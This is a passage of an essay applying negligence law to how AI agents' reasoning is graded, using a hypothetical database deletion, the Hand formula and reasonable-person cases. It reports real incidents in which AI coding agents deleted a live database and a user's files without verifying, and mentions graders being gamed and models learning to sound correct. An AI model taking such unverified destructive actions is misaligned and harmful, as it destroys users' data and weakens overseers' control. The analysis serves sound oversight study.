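# Standards of reasonable reasoning: what negligence law suggests for overseeing AI decisions

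## Judging a decision by its result or by its reasoning

Negligence is the tort, or civil wrong, of harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. It generates more litigation than any other tort, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*. In a negligence case, the court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done in the same circumstances, given what that person could have known at the time. People who oversee AI systems make similar judgments. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so an overseer can grade the reasoning as well as the result.

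An invented case shows how the two grades can differ. A company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands as well as write text) to cut its storage bill. The agent finds a database of old orders. It sees that no one has added a record for fourteen months and that the database's name does not appear in the company's main codebase. After these checks, which take less than a minute, it writes that the database looks abandoned and deletes it. Three weeks later, the finance team starts the annual tax return and discovers that the database held the only copy of records the team needs.

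The result was bad, but the action and the reasoning are separate matters. The action was a permanent deletion with no backup. The agent reasoned from two facts to the conclusion that nobody needed the data. Both facts were true, but neither had much bearing on whether somebody reads the records once a year. With equally thin reasoning, the agent could have acted more safely by first moving a copy to cheap storage, and the finance team would then have lost an afternoon at most. It could also have reasoned well and still lost the data. For example, it could have checked the company's access logs, which cover six months, and then asked the database's owner, who might have mistakenly confirmed in writing that nobody needed it.

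If the action stays the same, a deletion each time, four combinations of reasoning and result are possible:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The agent reads the logs and asks the owner, who says to go ahead. Nobody ever needs the data. | The agent reads the logs and asks the owner, who says to go ahead. The owner has forgotten the tax return. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The agent makes its one-minute check. Nobody ever needs the data. | The agent makes its one-minute check. The finance team needs the data. |

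Someone who grades by result alone will fail the agent with the forgetful owner and pass the lucky one. The seriousness of that mistake depends on how much a reviewer can infer from a single result. Suppose half of all deletions follow a brief check and half follow a thorough one, and that needed data is lost in one in 20 deletions after a brief check and one in 200 after a thorough check. Then ten in eleven of the deletions that go wrong follow a brief check, but so do nearly half of those that turn out fine. With these made-up rates, a reviewer has good evidence of carelessness when a deletion goes wrong, but can infer almost nothing about the agent's care when it turns out fine.

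Agents have made errors of this kind in real companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported the complaint of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit an obstacle during a routine task in a test environment. To get past it, the agent deleted a storage volume containing the live database and its recent backups at the firm's cloud provider, Railway. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not verified this. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* added that the firm eventually got the data back, and advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. That caution is fair because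 an explanation a model produces afterward is not a record of what it wrote before running the command.

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told a similar story. He had asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then blamed the loss on its own carelessness. The files later came back through Dropbox, a file storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Recovery reduced the lasting harm in both cases but didn't make the decisions any better.

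### What a negligence claim requires

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the defendant in a real lawsuit would be a person or a company. This example therefore replaces the agent with a human contractor who has the same database and the same one-minute check. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, lists four elements that the plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the breach was a cause of that harm.

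Duty would probably be easy to establish, since the contractor agreed to work on the company's systems. Breach means falling short of the standard of care, which is the care the law requires of a person in the circumstances. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the main considerations: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. Its text appears in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, an online casebook chapter. Here jurors would weigh a possibly permanent loss against the effort of sending one email.

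Under *General Negligence* (2021), another Massachusetts instruction, jurors decide causation by considering whether the same harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. Suppose the contractor had sent the email and the forgetful owner had replied that the database could be deleted. The data would have been lost anyway, so the claim would fail even though the contractor was careless. A bad result can therefore follow unsound reasoning without being caused by it. Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, because Railway's system accepted a destructive command without confirmation and stored backups on the same volume as the data. But under the instruction, other people's contributions do not excuse a careless defendant, whose negligence need not be the only cause of the harm or the largest.

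A negligence claim also requires damage. If nobody ever needs the old orders, the company has nothing to claim for, however careless the check was. Courts therefore hardly ever hear negligence claims about careless decisions that turned out well by luck (the lower left of the table).

Both Massachusetts instructions warn jurors against inferring carelessness from the harm alone. *General Negligence* states that an injury is not, by itself, evidence of negligence. An exception is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Jurors may, but need not, infer negligence from the incident alone if such incidents do not typically happen without it, the evidence rules out other causes, and the matter lay within the defendant's responsibility. The instruction's example is a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient.

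This is close to the arithmetic about brief and thorough checks. Harm is evidence of carelessness when careful people rarely cause it, but it is little or no evidence when they cause it about as often as careless people do. Statistically, the general warning might be too strict, because on the made-up rates any lost database is some evidence of carelessness. But jurors already know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict, which seems a decent reason for the warning.

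The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law. The jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant breached it, and according to *Motor Vehicle Negligence* a judge may take that question from the jury only when no rational view of the evidence could support a finding of negligence. The plaintiff has to show that each element is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Common law courts outside the United States mostly try negligence cases without a jury, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and nearly everywhere the great majority of claims settle before trial.

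In technical cases, expert witnesses explain what practitioners do and what precautions were feasible, but they do not decide the case. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and found that courts treat technical standards mainly as evidence, often to support an expert's testimony, and decide for themselves what was reasonable.

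Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not they took care, so a court would not need to inquire into care at all. The contractor with the forgetful owner and the contractor with the one-minute check would both pay. Hurwitz and Lu give early aviation as the standard example. Flying exposed the public to poorly understood risks, and the law treated it as so hazardous that care was no defence.

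Recklessness, by contrast, requires more fault than negligence. Under the Massachusetts instruction *Recklessness* (2022), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended the act, though not necessarily the harm, and that the act made serious injury or death highly likely. The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant knew of the risk, or had facts available that made it obvious, and disregarded it. The instruction describes recklessness as different in kind from negligence, because a negligent person may simply not have been paying attention. A missing tax file would fall far short of this standard. A contractor who deleted a database after seeing hospital staff read drug doses from it might well be reckless.

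Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have not interpreted the key parts of the definition of recklessness consistently. The distinction between recklessness and negligence is still useful for someone reading an agent's written reasoning, because an agent that never looked for live users needs a different correction from one that noted them and went ahead.

### What an overseer of AI can grade

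The text that a model writes while working towards an answer or action is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, represents a complete attempt at a task as a sequence:

τ = (x, z₁, z₂, …, z_T, y)

Here x is the task, each z is an intermediate step, and y is the final answer or action. In the database case, x is the request to cut the storage bill, the steps are the two lookups and the conclusion that the database looks abandoned, and y is the command to delete. The trace is the part of the intermediate steps that is written out. Bista warns that producing such text does not guarantee good reasoning. The text also may not reflect what produced the answer.

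Outcome supervision trains or grades a model only on its final result. In the simplest version, the model gets 1 if its answer passes a check and 0 if it does not. Process supervision scores each step the model took to reach that result, for a total of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The two can also be combined.

The answer to a sum or the output of a computer program can often be checked immediately, but the outcome of an agent's work is harder to establish. The tax records that turned out to be missing are not in the sequence above. An overseer who graded the run on the day would have seen a smaller storage bill and recorded a success.

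The scores sometimes come from people or automatic tests, and often from an AI grader, a language model used to evaluate another model's output or reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. The problem is to evaluate 0 raised to the power 5^6431564. The first of the candidate solution's three paragraphs states that the exponent is a huge positive integer. The second states that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, and concludes that the answer is 1. The third gives 1 as the final answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, grades the paragraphs in turn. It marks the first as correct and the second as wrong, explaining that the rule is true but applied backwards, since 0 is the base here and the large number is the exponent. It marks the third as wrong because it relies on the second.

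Checking the final answer would also have caught this error, since the right answer is 0. But if the base were 1 instead of 0, the same backwards use of the rule would again give 1, which would be correct. The solution would then get full marks under outcome supervision, and only someone who read the second paragraph could tell that anything had gone wrong.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes the broader danger that models learn to reach right answers through memorised patterns and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. A final score also gives little help in finding a fault. Bista asks which step in a solution of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) caused a wrong answer, and the score cannot show this. Juries face a similar question when they consider causation.

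Process supervision also has a weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a reward based on the final answer is reliable and hard to cheat as long as the check is trustworthy. Models that score individual steps learn to do so from data and can be biased, badly calibrated or open to gaming. An overseer who judges reasoning instead of results therefore gets more detail but can be somewhat less certain that the grade is right.

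### Why compare the two, and a first limit

Outcome supervision is much like strict liability, since neither examines how much care was taken. Process supervision is closer to negligence. In both law and AI oversight, someone who often knows the result must judge whether a decision made without that knowledge was good enough. Hurwitz and Lu describe tort law as evaluation after the fact, in contrast to regulation, which sets requirements in advance. Courts have spent nearly two centuries working out how to make such judgments under the modern reasonable person standard, whereas people have been grading AI reasoning for only a few years. The legal record includes arguments about what counts as evidence of care and who is fit to assess it.

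But courts and overseers want different things from the judgment. A tort case begins when an injured person asks for a remedy, usually money from the person who caused the injury. Scholars disagree about how central compensation is. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American jurist whose 1881 book *The Common Law* shaped the modern debate, thought compensation could not be the purpose of tort law, because lawsuits are such an expensive way to deliver it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the purpose was to hold people responsible for the damage they do and to deter others from creating dangers. Later writers either treated compensation and deterrence as joint purposes or stressed one of the two.

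An overseer grades a decision to train a model, correct a particular action, or choose which model to use, rather than to compensate an injured plaintiff. Careless decisions that turned out well are therefore among the most useful things to find. A court can ignore the contractor whose one-minute check happened to do no harm, but if an overseer ignores the same check by an agent, it may recur in thousands of other runs, and training under outcome supervision will have rewarded it. The overseer can also ask for more than reasonable care, because marking down a barely adequate check doesn't make anyone pay damages.

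Training a model on scores for its reasoning steps also changes the model, far more directly than a verdict changes a defendant, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Bista warns that if the grader favours steps that merely look valid, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

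## The reasonable person and the weighing of risk

The contractor who makes a one-minute check may honestly believe that nobody needs the database. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the English Court of Common Pleas had to decide whether that kind of honest belief is a defence.

Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that belonged to Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire on its own, and people warned Menlove about his rick repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he replied that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse, and the rick burst into flames. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

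The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man in the same circumstances, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. They also argued that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a test because people's abilities differ so much.

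Chief Justice Tindal used that last point against them. If judgment differs so much from person to person, he said, a test based on each person's own judgment would vary like the length of people's feet and would be no rule at all. He added that juries had always been able to decide whether someone had taken the care of a prudent man. The court refused the new trial.

Tindal's reason was practical, while Oliver Wendell Holmes later gave one that had more to do with the neighbours, in a passage quoted in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018). Holmes wrote that when people live in society, the general welfare requires them to give up some of their individual peculiarities, and those who fall below ordinary intelligence and prudence do so at their own risk. Vaughan lost his cottages whether Menlove was foolish or merely careless. A drawback of this view is that a court can find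 someone negligent for missing a danger they were not able to see.

Menlove was probably not such a person. One of the other judges thought his remark about chancing it showed that he had his insurance in mind. If so, he judged his own interests rather well, because a fire would cost him little and the cottages were somebody else's. He might still have been liable for bad faith under a best-judgment test, but only if the jury could work out what he had been thinking.

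A well-known definition of negligence comes from *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), a case about a fire-plug that iced up. Baron Alderson defined it as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. This doesn't specify how careful the reasonable man is. Part of the answer is in an earlier Massachusetts case, *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), which appears in Witt and Tani's casebook chapter *Liability for Unintentional Harms*. Kendall was trying to separate his dog from Brown's when he raised his stick over his shoulder and hit Brown in the eye. Chief Justice Shaw wrote that ordinary care varies with the circumstances. Someone firing a gun on an open marsh needs less care than someone firing it in a town, where the shot is much more likely to hit somebody.

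### Learned Hand's formula

Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit put these considerations into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the barge Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines but apparently didn't secure them well enough, and soon afterwards all six barges drifted away. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank. Two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

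The tug's side was to blame for the lines. Hand needed a test for a different issue, which was whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, had also been careless in leaving it unattended. If so, the company would have to bear part of its own loss. Hand went through decisions about absent bargees going back to 1843 and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

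B < P × L

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that keeping a bargee aboard is a real burden, because a barge must not be "the bargee's prison". The court held narrowly that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse, and this bargee's excuse was invented. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but could recover the collision damage in full, since the men on the lines would have ignored a bargee's protests.

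Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, defines P more exactly as the increase in the probability of harm from omitting the precaution. The formula therefore tests one omitted precaution at a time, and the person alleging negligence has to name it.

### The database in numbers

Suppose it would cost the company $40,000 to rebuild the missing order records. On the made-up rates used earlier, a brief check ends in the loss of needed data one time in 20 and a thorough check one time in 200. The thorough check means reading the access logs and asking the owner, which takes $60 of people's time. Leaving it out raises the probability of loss by 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045, so

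P × L = 0.045 × $40,000 = $1,800

The burden is a thirtieth of that. By Hand's test, the contractor with the one-minute check was negligent.

The contractor could instead have paid $180 to keep a copy in cheap storage for a year. A copy doesn't change the chance of deleting something that people need, but it makes the mistake much cheaper, because someone can restore the data for $400 of staff time. The possible combinations compare as follows.

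| Precaution | Its cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Thorough check only | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| Copy only | $180 | $20 | $200 |
| Both | $240 | $2 | $242 |

Making only the copy is the cheapest choice. Once the copy exists, a thorough check lowers the expected loss by only $18, so it isn't worth $60. Someone who can undo a mistake needs to know less before acting. The table also implies, slightly absurdly, that a contractor who checks thoroughly but makes no copy is, on a strict reading, negligent by a margin of $18, because a $180 copy would have lowered the expected loss by $198. No jury would reason like that, and nobody knows the inputs nearly well enough to justify it.

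The same arithmetic works for deliberation. A further check is worth making as long as

c < ΔP × L

where c is the cost of the check and ΔP is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a wrong deletion. Suppose that copying is impossible and that the brief check has left a 5% risk. Reading the logs costs $5 and brings the risk down to 3%, which saves $800 on average. Asking the owner costs $55 and brings it down to 0.5%, which saves another $1,000. Interviewing every head of department would cost $900 and bring it down to 0.3%, a saving of $80. So the contractor can reasonably stop once the owner has replied, even though the owner may be wrong.

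Checking is valuable here only because it can change the decision. Going over the same two facts for another ten minutes leaves the risk about the same, however diligent the notes look, which is a reason not to reward a reasoning trace for its length. If the item is a scratch file that would cost $100 to recreate, asking the owner saves about $2.50 on average but still costs $55, so an agent that asks about everything wastes people's time. Reading the logs might cost an agent a few cents, so it has less excuse than the contractor for skipping them, but the owner's time costs the same whichever of them asks.

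The result depends on whose estimate of P counts. Suppose the contractor thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that anyone would need the data. By that estimate, even a perfect check would save only $40 on average, so skipping a $60 check was sensible. Menlove made the same defence. The Restatement (Third) of Torts blocks it by referring to the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity of harm, which means that P is the figure a reasonable person would have reached in the contractor's place. A court can set that figure from outside, but an agent in the middle of a task has only its own first estimate. If that estimate is much too low, the agent will see no point in looking for the evidence that would correct it. Someone who grades the trace therefore needs to examine how the agent estimated the risk, as well as whether the action made sense given that estimate.

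An article in JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law and technology journal, applies the Hand formula to human oversight of AI. It objects that laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person has the attention and technical insight to monitor the system. In Hand's terms, an overseer who cannot follow what the system is doing adds to the burden of precaution (B) and hardly reduces the probability of harm (P).

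### Objections to the formula

The usual complaint is that nobody has the numbers. Hand conceded this in a later case, and Jaeger reports the standard reply that people can weigh a moderate cost against a remote but severe danger without putting dollars on either. Occasionally the figures do exist, as in Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp. (1988). Zapata lost money to forged checks and blamed its bank, which compared signatures on only a small random sample. Inspecting every check would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and stopped few if any additional forgeries. Zapata argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant, but the court disagreed and found for the bank.

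A deeper objection is that the formula ignores who bears the loss. It doesn't require a $500 precaution that would spare a stranger an expected loss of $499, or one that would spare 499 strangers an expected loss of one dollar each. Theorists who follow Kant think this gets the morality of risk wrong because people are free and equal, so nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent. On the strictest versions of this view, the cost of avoiding the risk is irrelevant. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (2023) rejects the formula even as an ideal for courts to approximate.

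The strict Kantian view must separate significant from insignificant risks, since almost any drive to work puts other people at some risk, but it cannot use the burden of precautions to do so. Softer versions give the burden some weight, though less than the risk. Still, the objection shows that the formula is weakest when a firm's agent endangers outsiders, because the firm saves on checks and somebody else suffers the loss. In the database example, the same company saves money on checking and loses its records, so it is fair enough to add the two up.

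Critics also say that the formula describes hardly any real verdicts, because jurors are instructed only about reasonable care and are not given the formula. Its defenders answer that jurors weigh costs and risks intuitively. Jaeger tested this in five experiments with 1,046 people, who read short accident cases that stated B, P and L in plain language and then judged the defendant's conduct. Participants found conduct more unreasonable when the precaution cost less than the risk it would have removed. But they also reacted more strongly than the formula allows to the size of the risk, particularly its probability, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This persisted even when Jaeger told them what the cost-benefit analysis recommended.

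So the defenders are partly right. A 5% chance of losing $40,000 and a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $4 million both carry an expected loss of $2,000, but Jaeger's results suggest that people would judge the first gamble more harshly. Jaeger reads this as a moral concern with significant risks. That concern may be sound in ordinary accident cases, but it would be worrying in people who review AI systems for rare and very large failures. However, the participants judged short written cases and did not deliberate as a jury does.

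### Between the average and the ideal

If jurors don't simply calculate, they must get their idea of reasonable care from somewhere else. A statistical theory equates the reasonable with the average, while a rival prescriptive theory equates it with what people ought to do. Tobia tested a mixture of the two. Forty-eight people said what amount was reasonable for 20 everyday things, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year. Tobia compared their answers with averages and ideals that other people had given in an earlier study. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items, and for 18 when another 59 people answered the same questions while imagining themselves on a jury.

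A third experiment, with 217 people, used thirteen quantities closer to real legal disputes. Participants estimated that defendants wait an average of 17 weeks for a criminal trial, and they considered seven weeks ideal and ten weeks reasonable. For returning a product, they gave an average of four weeks, an ideal of six and a reasonable period of five. The statistical results were less clear than in the first two experiments. Among people who answered without the legal framing, ideals predicted judgments of reasonableness but averages did not do so significantly. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews later studies and concludes that they favour an intermediate standard over either intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral standard.

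Tobia asked for amounts, and the amount of checking before a deletion is only one part of a decision under risk. Still, the result fits the database example fairly well. If most engineers glance at the date of the last entry, and an ideal engineer would interview every department, then the reasonable engineer probably reads the logs and writes to the owner. The result also means that poor common practice can lower the standard, because jurors rely partly on what is common. Courts accept this only within limits. Rane (2024), in *Position*, a paper on reasonableness in AI, gives the example of texting while driving, which the average driver may do occasionally but the reasonable driver does not.

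### Rules, standards and allowances

Lawyers call reasonable care a standard rather than a rule. A rule states exactly what counts as compliance, like a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, while a standard calls for judgment. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) explain the difference using a spill in a grocery store. The law requires the store to take reasonable care in the circumstances, rather than to mop up within a fixed time such as three minutes. Reasonable care might mean one minute by the entrance on a busy Saturday and much longer in an empty storeroom. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco also put Tobia's questions to language models and found that the answers broadly tracked people's.

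Rules are easier to apply and obey than standards, but they fit unusual cases badly. Suppose a company tells its agents never to delete anything without a backup. An automatic test can enforce this, but the agent will then keep gigabytes of temporary files, and it can technically comply by copying the order records to a folder that empties itself every night. The standard "take reasonable care with company data" covers both situations, but somebody has to decide what it means each time. Negligence law uses both rules and standards. An article on AI liability in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that a legislature can set fixed requirements for well-defined situations such as traffic, and that breaking one can itself count as proof of unreasonableness, which lawyers call negligence per se. A company could do the same with its agents by setting rules for the few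 commands it knows are dangerous and leaving the rest to judgment.

A standard also allows for who is acting and under what pressure. American courts compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, but a child who does something dangerous that normally only adults do, such as driving a car, has to meet the adult standard. In a sudden emergency, people need only act as a reasonable person would in that emergency. A driver who swerves around a falling tree has a second to choose, so the law does not require the choice that a minute's thought would have produced. Drivers who caused the emergency through their own carelessness remain answerable for that carelessness. Superior skill raises the standard, because a reasonable person with special knowledge would use it, but inferior skill generally doesn't lower it, as in Menlove's case.

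The driving exception, which holds children to the adult standard when they drive, seems a better guide to new AI models than the leniency children usually receive. A company that gives an inexperienced agent the power to delete live databases has given it adult work. The allowance for emergencies will rarely apply to agents either. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data, for example, was doing a routine task and had time to ask first. Superior skill is the most relevant of these adjustments, because when a model can read six months of logs in seconds, the effort of reading them is a poor excuse for skipping them.

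### Whose competence sets the bar for an AI system?

An AI agent is better than any person at some things and worse than most people at others, so it is not obvious whom to compare it with when judging its care. Rane starts with people, arguing that AI systems are entering areas of life where human behaviour has set the norm, and that American law governs much of that behaviour by comparing it with what a reasonable person would have done. She concludes that AI researchers should make reasonable behaviour an explicit goal and test for it.

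She argues in part that reasonableness differs from intelligence, and that researchers mostly measure intelligence. An error rate shows how often a system fails, but not whether people can understand, work around and limit its failures. Two agents might each lose data in one of every 200 deletions. Colleagues can learn to double-check with owners if an agent errs only when an owner gives it wrong information, but they can't do much about an agent that errs at random.

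Rane also uses *Vaughan v. Menlove* to argue that a record of erratic behaviour does not excuse more of it, either for a model or for the people responsible for the model. She cites *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949) against the objection that nobody can predict what a model will do. A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. Although nobody could have foreseen the rat, the court held the company liable because a careful person would have expected an explosion from gasoline near a flame. Similarly, a company that knows its model sometimes behaves unpredictably can foresee trouble without foreseeing its exact form.

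This is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't settle how to judge the model. In the rat case the court assessed the company's decision to use gasoline, which corresponds to the decision to deploy an AI system. A company can act reasonably in deploying an agent that then makes an unreasonable choice, or carelessly deploy one that happens to choose well. Rane accepts other limits, such as that a Go program shouldn't be restricted to moves a reasonable person would consider. Ideas of reasonableness also differ between places, so a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks might flag farmers protecting their livestock. She treats the human standard as a minimum for systems that affect people's lives, and she doubts that anyone can reduce it to a number in advance.

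In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injuries at a higher rate than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same activity. He argues that comparing AI with people alone sets too low a standard, because AI can and should outperform them at many tasks, and that comparing it only with other AI systems often fails because too few exist.

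Suppose that in one year human drivers cover 990 million miles and have 1,980 injury crashes, which is 2 per million miles. A new driverless fleet covers 10 million miles and has 15, or 1.5 per million. The pooled rate is

(1,980 + 15) ÷ (990 + 10) = 1.995 crashes per million miles

and the fleet passes. Some years later, people drive 500 million miles with 1,000 crashes, and AI systems, including this fleet, drive 500 million with 250. The pooled rate is now 1,250 ÷ 1,000 = 1.25. If the fleet still has 1.5 crashes per million miles, it fails, although it has become no worse. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard demands more as AI improves and spreads. It is still fairly lenient in the meantime. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles would pass in the later year with more than twice the average rate for AI.

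In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024), Diamantis confirmed that if a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, its maker would owe nothing as long as the system has fewer accidents than the baseline. Above the baseline, the firm would pay for the accidents its system causes. Chance could easily decide which side of the baseline a small fleet falls on. A fleet whose true rate was exactly 1.25 would have 15 or more crashes in 10 million miles over a quarter of the time.

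The best current systems, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, would easily pass Diamantis's test. *Ten Times Safer*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, cites Waymo's figures for more than 220 million miles. They show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks in the same cities. Under Diamantis's proposal, people injured by a Waymo car could not recover damages from the company in negligence, even if the car had made an elementary mistake.

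That is because Diamantis measures accident rates and does not examine reasoning. He calls his test a negligence standard, but it has more in common with outcome supervision applied to a whole fleet. Pooling many results removes much of the luck that makes a single result misleading, which is an advantage over judging an agent by one lost database. But if everyone who deletes databases loses needed data one time in 15, an agent that always makes the one-minute check and loses it one time in 20 is "reasonable", and so is every careless deletion it makes. The rate doesn't help an overseer find those deletions. The test also needs a unit of activity to count, such as miles, and enough accidents to measure, which nobody wants to wait for where a single failure could be disastrous.

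Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* suggests a more demanding comparison that applies to a single event. Suppose a driverless car hits a child who suddenly appears in the road. The car may have done well compared with an average driver, but a prudent driver would have slowed down before the child came into view. The newsletter argues that we expect this foresight from bus and taxi drivers, and that driverless taxis do the same job.

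Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models and is used in training them. Anthropic relies mainly on judgment and keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as serious help with biological weapons. For ordinary work, it asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Its examples include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, being honest about mistakes and staying within one's authority. Much of this concerns how Claude works rather than how the work turns out, so a reviewer can apply it to a careless deletion that did no harm.

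This professional is a much higher standard than the reasonable person of negligence law and is closer to the ideal end of Tobia's scale, so an agent could fall short of it and still have taken reasonable care. A high standard makes sense for a document used to train a model, but a reviewer deciding whether a particular run was unacceptable would also need a lower threshold.

Anthropic also tells Claude to adjust for the ways it differs from a human professional, and these adjustments resemble the law's allowances for circumstances. Claude has reason to be more cautious because it often cannot verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and it may have no colleague to consult. It also works at a far larger scale, and copies of a model tend to repeat the same mistake because they share the same weights. This changes the calculation in the database example. Spending $5,000 to write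 a better deletion procedure would be a waste for one contractor with one database. But if copies of an agent delete 1,000 such databases, replacing the brief check with the thorough one saves about $1.74 million after the cost of the checks.

The guidance on destructive actions is close to Hand's test without the formula. Claude should take special care with these actions, because stopping to get a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the cost just before one. In the example, confirmation takes $55 of the owner's time, against an expected saving of $1,000.

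## Whether the law judges reasoning or only conduct

On the orthodox view, negligence law judges only a defendant's conduct, although comparing it with AI oversight seems to assume that courts also examine the defendant's reasoning. Malcomson's modern statement of this view, in *Breach of Duty in Negligence*, is that a court deciding fault compares the person's actions with a reasonable person's and does not assess anyone's state of mind. A driver who crosses town thinking about dinner, but keeps to a safe speed and stops for pedestrians, is not negligent.

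American scholars argued about this in the 1920s, and Green's *The Negligence Issue* (Yale Law Journal, 1928) sets out the two main positions. Henry Edgerton had surveyed many writers who treated negligence as a mental state, such as indifference or inattention, and he thought they were all wrong. He defined negligence as conduct abnormally likely to cause harm. "Due care" required a person to behave as safely as a normal person would, but not to care about anything. He also worried that jurors who heard negligence defined as inattention would take the definition literally and look for inattention. Warren Seavey replied that the test was only partly objective, since nobody can call conduct reasonable without considering some qualities of the person acting.

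Green thought neither of them had explained what a judge should tell a jury. In a footnote, he also asked Edgerton why the law should exclude mental phenomena if they are factors in conduct. That is a good question to ask about decisions like deleting a database, because a deletion is a single command, and whatever makes it careful or careless happens beforehand. A driver's inattention, by contrast, usually shows in the driving.

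Some of what happens beforehand is itself conduct. The contractor either did or didn't read the access logs and write to the owner, and a court can treat a missing email as an omitted precaution without establishing what the contractor was thinking. The step from "no new records for fourteen months" to "nobody needs this" is only an inference. The record of an agent's run contains both conduct, in the commands it ran, and inference, in the text it wrote between them. Negligence law offers much more guidance on the commands than on the text.

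### The windows at Jubilee Road

In 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a defendant could be careful without having thought about its decision. In 1989 the council in Rhymney Valley, Wales, began replacing the windows in its 9,000 homes. The new windows at 103 Jubilee Road had toughened double glazing and a handle that locked with a removable key. William Adams and his wife moved in two years later with three children, aged seven, four and three. They kept the main windows locked to stop the children falling out and burglars getting in, and hung the key downstairs.

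One night that October the staircase caught fire. Mrs Adams was upstairs with the children and couldn't open the bedroom window. She eventually smashed the glass and fell through it, badly injuring herself, and the children died. Both sides accepted that the children would probably have escaped if she had been able to open the window.

The council could have fitted handles with a release button instead of a key. According to Building, a trade magazine, a member of the housing staff had picked the key lock without consulting the fire service, the police or the British Standards. At the trial, a fire officer and two other experts criticised the choice, while an architect, an engineer and a surveyor thought it best to lock a window of that size when small children were around. The judge found that any competent designer of the time would have made the same decision.

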